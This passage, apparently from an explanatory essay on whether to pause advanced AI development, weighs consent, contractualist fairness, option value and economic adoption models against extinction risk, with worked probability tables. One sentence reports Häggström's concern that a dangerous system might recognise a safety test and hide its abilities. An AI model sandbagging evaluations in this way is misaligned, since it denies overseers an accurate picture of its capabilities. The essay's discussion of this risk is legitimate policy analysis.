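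Hansson's own answer is that everyone has a right not to be exposed to risk, which others may override if the exposure belongs to a fair system that works to that person's advantage. Your neighbour's driving endangers you, but you may drive too, and you both benefit from a society with cars. AI development is much less reciprocal. A few companies choose the risk, and a farmer who has never used their products bears as much of it as their executives do. Guaranteeing everyone the resulting cures would make the system fairer. It still might not work to everyone's advantage, since a healthy young person would do better to wait if a year's delay removed most of the danger.

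Häggström argues that AI companies need democratic consent from well-informed voters, in elections where AI risk is a central issue. Medical patients can refuse treatment, but he notes that giving everyone the same right over new technology would stop progress. Democratic consent is weaker than individual consent, because the losing side would still bear the risk, as would people in countries that had no vote.

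### The people who die waiting

A cancer patient who dies during a pause did not agree to it either. The ban that Scher and colleagues propose could last for decades, and most of the people it affected would have no vote in the United States or China.

Supporters of a pause can reply that a right not to be killed is stronger than a right to be rescued. Suppose a drug would save your life, but making it carries a 5% risk of an explosion that would kill everyone in your town. You have no right to have it made without your neighbours' agreement, even though you will die without it. But a ban goes beyond failing to rescue people, because it stops others from trying. And most people who believe in such rights think they can be overridden when enough lives are at stake. If 620 million deaths are enough, supporters cannot justify a ten-year delay by appealing to consent alone, and must also compare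 the number of lives saved and lost.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson uses the term "Faust parameter" for the highest risk of extinction a person would accept in return for advanced AI. He puts his own at 2%, partly because AI might protect us from other dangers. The researchers' median estimate is above 2% and the superforecasters' is below it. Häggström warns against applying such a limit separately to each new model, since the risks would add up.

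The consent argument therefore applies only if the risk is well above the everyday level, and it applies to the launch rather than to the length of the delay. If the one-year pause lowered the risk from 15% to 5%, launching afterwards would still require agreement, as it would after the two longer pauses, which would leave the risk at 14% or more. So the argument supports pausing until people agree or the risk falls to the everyday level, and gives no special support to a fixed pause of one year or ten. If well-informed voters had already accepted the 15% risk, the argument would not count against an immediate launch.

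### The strongest complaint

The philosopher T. M. Scanlon developed contractualism, a moral theory in which an action is wrong if someone could reasonably reject any principle that permits it. On a natural reading, we compare people's complaints one at a time and choose the option that leaves the weakest complaint. In Scanlon's example, Jones is suffering painful electric shocks in a television transmitter room, and the only way to rescue him is to interrupt the broadcast of a World Cup match for fifteen minutes. We should rescue Jones no matter how many people are watching, because no single viewer has a complaint as serious as his.

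To apply this to AI, suppose that a healthy young person has a 0.1% chance of dying each year and an old, sick person has a 30% chance. Suppose also that an immediate launch has a 15% risk of killing everyone, and that a successful launch saves everyone still alive. The table shows each person's chance of living to benefit.

| | Young and healthy | Old and sick |
|---|---|---|
| Launch now | 85% | 85% |
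| One-year pause | 94.9% | 66.5% |
| Ten-year pause | 85.1% | 2.4% |
| One-in-a-million pause | 84.2% | 2.4% |

An immediate launch leaves the young person about 10 percentage points worse off than the one-year pause does. But the pause leaves the old person 18.5 points worse off than an immediate launch, so the old person's complaint against pausing is stronger than the young person's complaint against launching, even though the pause saves far more lives than it loses. The ten-year pause leaves the young person about a tenth of a point better off and the old person over 80 points worse off. The one-in-a-million pause is worse for both.

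Comparing expected deaths may not settle which option is right. In a case from *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, a factory with a gas leak can either send in a repairman, who will have a 90% chance of dying, or release the gas and give each of 10,000 neighbours a 0.1% chance of dying. Releasing the gas kills ten people in expectation, but Hansson thinks a rational person may still refuse to send the repairman, because it would be unfair to him. A pause would similarly expose the old and sick to a high risk of death in order to reduce a smaller risk to everyone else.

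The conclusion about the one-year pause changes if AI would help people less. Suppose a successful launch adds only 20 years to each life, and the young person would otherwise have 60 years left and the old person about three. An immediate launch then lowers the young person's life expectancy by about eight years, while the pause lowers the old person's by a little over three.

A delay before cures arrive has a similar effect. If cures come five years after the launch, the old person will probably die before then, with or without a pause. Compared with an immediate launch, the one-year pause lowers their chance of living to benefit by only three points, from 14% to 11%, while the young person still has about ten points at stake. If everyone's yearly risk of death stays constant, the one-year pause passes this test if it lowers the risk of extinction by at least about 4.5 points. The ten-year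 pause fails even with these changes.

### Complaints before and after the outcome

These comparisons take what philosophers call the ex ante view, which is based on people's prospects before anyone knows who will die. The ex post view is based on the complaint of whoever turns out worst off. In *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk*, Steuwer (2021) compares the two views using different ways to stop a deadly comet.

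In one case, a giant roulette wheel in the sky will kill exactly one of 40 million Californians. On the ex ante view, each person has a tiny complaint, but on the ex post view, someone is certain to die and that person has a full-strength complaint. In another case, a gas has a one-in-40-million chance of killing every Californian. Everyone will share the same fate, so on both views each person has the same tiny complaint. The expected number of deaths in each case is one.

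Extinction from AI resembles the gas example, while deaths during a pause resemble the wheel example. On the ex post view, a government that pauses must justify itself to someone who will certainly die and would otherwise have had an 85% chance of rescue, whereas a government that launches now must justify itself only to people whose chance of survival is ten percentage points lower than it could have been. Even the one-year pause therefore fails on this view, however long cures take to arrive. Steuwer defends a form of the ex ante view that also helps the dying, because anyone whose fate is already settled, such as a person with an undetected cancer, has a full complaint. Suikkanen would count both the harms that occur and the risks people live under, but this doesn't clearly favour a pause, since the dying live under a grave risk too.

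Supporters of a pause could argue that a complaint about being killed is stronger than one about not being rescued. If cures were immediate, the complaint about being killed would have to count about twice as much to justify the one-year pause on the ex ante view, and 8.5 times as much on the ex post view. To justify the ten-year pause, it would have to count more than 500 times as much even on the ex ante view.

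The gas case also gives us reason to be wary of contractualism here. If complaints are never added up, a risk to everyone is no worse than the same risk to one person. That may be right when the harm is missing a football match, but it is a serious fault in the theory when the harm is human extinction.

### When waiting keeps a choice open

Someone who is neither cautious nor concerned about fairness may still want to wait. Consider an average person who only wants to minimise their chance of dying in the next twenty years. Without advanced AI, they have a 7.5% chance of dying in each decade. Advanced AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone, and otherwise it would prevent all deaths. Suppose that ten years of research would show for certain whether the AI is safe, and that people would launch it only if it is.

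| Plan | Dies in first decade | Dies in second decade | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never launch | 7.5% | 6.9% | 14.4% |
| Launch now | 10% | 0% | 10% |
| Wait, learn the truth, then decide | 7.5% | 0.7% | 8.2% |
| Wait, learn nothing, then launch | 7.5% | 9.3% | 16.8% |

Waiting is best if the research succeeds, although launching now is better than never launching. Unlike the precautionary principle, this calculation gives the worst outcome no special weight. Waiting has what economists call option value, because people who wait can still change their plan when they learn something, whereas nobody can reverse an extinction.

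If the research reveals nothing, waiting is the worst plan. Waiting ten years is better than launching immediately only if the research has at least a 79% chance of exposing a system that would kill everyone. Häggström doubts that present safety tests could achieve this, because a system capable enough to be dangerous might recognise a test and hide its abilities. Even with perfect research, waiting is worthwhile for this person only if the initial risk is above about 8% for a ten-year wait, or about 0.9% for a one-year wait.

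The argument also fails if the pause is too hard to reverse. In this example, launching now is better if a pause has more than about a 29% chance of becoming permanent. The true threshold is probably lower, because a permanent ban would continue to lead to deaths after the twenty years end.

The risk reductions in the three example pauses already include the benefit of anything people would learn, so adding option value would count it twice. If the risk of extinction starts at 15%, the one-year pause lowers this person's chance of dying within twenty years to 5.7%. The ten-year pause raises it to about 20% and the one-in-a-million pause to about 21%. A government could improve on a fixed ten-year pause by checking each year and launching early if the evidence is reassuring, much as developers do in Bostrom's safety-testing model.

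### Economic models of slow adoption

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model an economy that can adopt a new technology one sector at a time. Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate, also signed the Statement on Superintelligence. In the model, the new technology grows faster than the old one but may turn out to be disastrous, and a sector that has adopted it may be unable to switch back. Households are risk-neutral, and as time passes without a disaster, people come to think one is less likely. For example, if they start with a 10% belief that a disaster is coming and think that, if so, it has a 10% chance of striking each year, their belief falls to about 4% after ten years without one.

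In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, the best policy is to adopt a new technology in a sector once its extra output exceeds the expected loss. That loss depends on how likely a disaster is, how likely the sector is to be stuck with the technology, and how much damage would follow. The least dangerous sectors should therefore adopt first, and under fairly weak conditions adoption should speed up only when a disaster seems unlikely. Companies that do not bear all the damage adopt too quickly, so Acemoglu and Lensman suggest taxes, or a ban on the technology's use in the most dangerous sectors until the risk is low enough.

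They also find that if the possible damage is large, then beyond a certain growth rate, the faster a technology grows, the more slowly it should be adopted. Faster growth makes a later disaster worse, and it makes a short delay matter less compared with the wealth still to come. As the growth rate approaches the rate at which people discount the future, the best level of adoption falls to zero. This extreme result resembles the argument from the size of the future, but the basic case for gradual adoption does not depend on it.

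Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, challenges the assumption that people learn by waiting. In his two-period model, harm comes to light only through use, and wider use makes it more likely that people will notice. Suppose that AI brings a benefit of 1 in each period, that it may also cause damage of 10, and that the second period counts for 90% as much as the first. The best policy then depends on how likely the damage is:

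| | Adopt fully if the chance of damage is | Adopt partly if it is |
|---|---|---|
| Use teaches nothing | below 10% | never |
| Use reveals harm and people can reverse adoption | below about 17% | never |
| Use reveals harm but adoption is permanent | below about 5.5% | between about 5.5% and 12% |

When people can reverse their adoption of AI, the chance to learn from using it is a reason to adopt it faster, even if they expect it to do more harm than good at first. *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, in *Economic Policy*, lists misinformation and disruption to education among the harms that are hard to assess without real use.

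Society can recover from harms like those, but not from extinction. Acemoglu and Lensman's model has a related limit. People survive the disasters in it and can stop adopting the technology elsewhere, whereas a single superintelligent system might cause extinction. Both models fit a policy of letting people use existing AI widely while delaying much more powerful systems. It is uncertain how much using existing AI would teach anyone about superintelligence, since a far more capable system might fail in ways that weaker ones never did.
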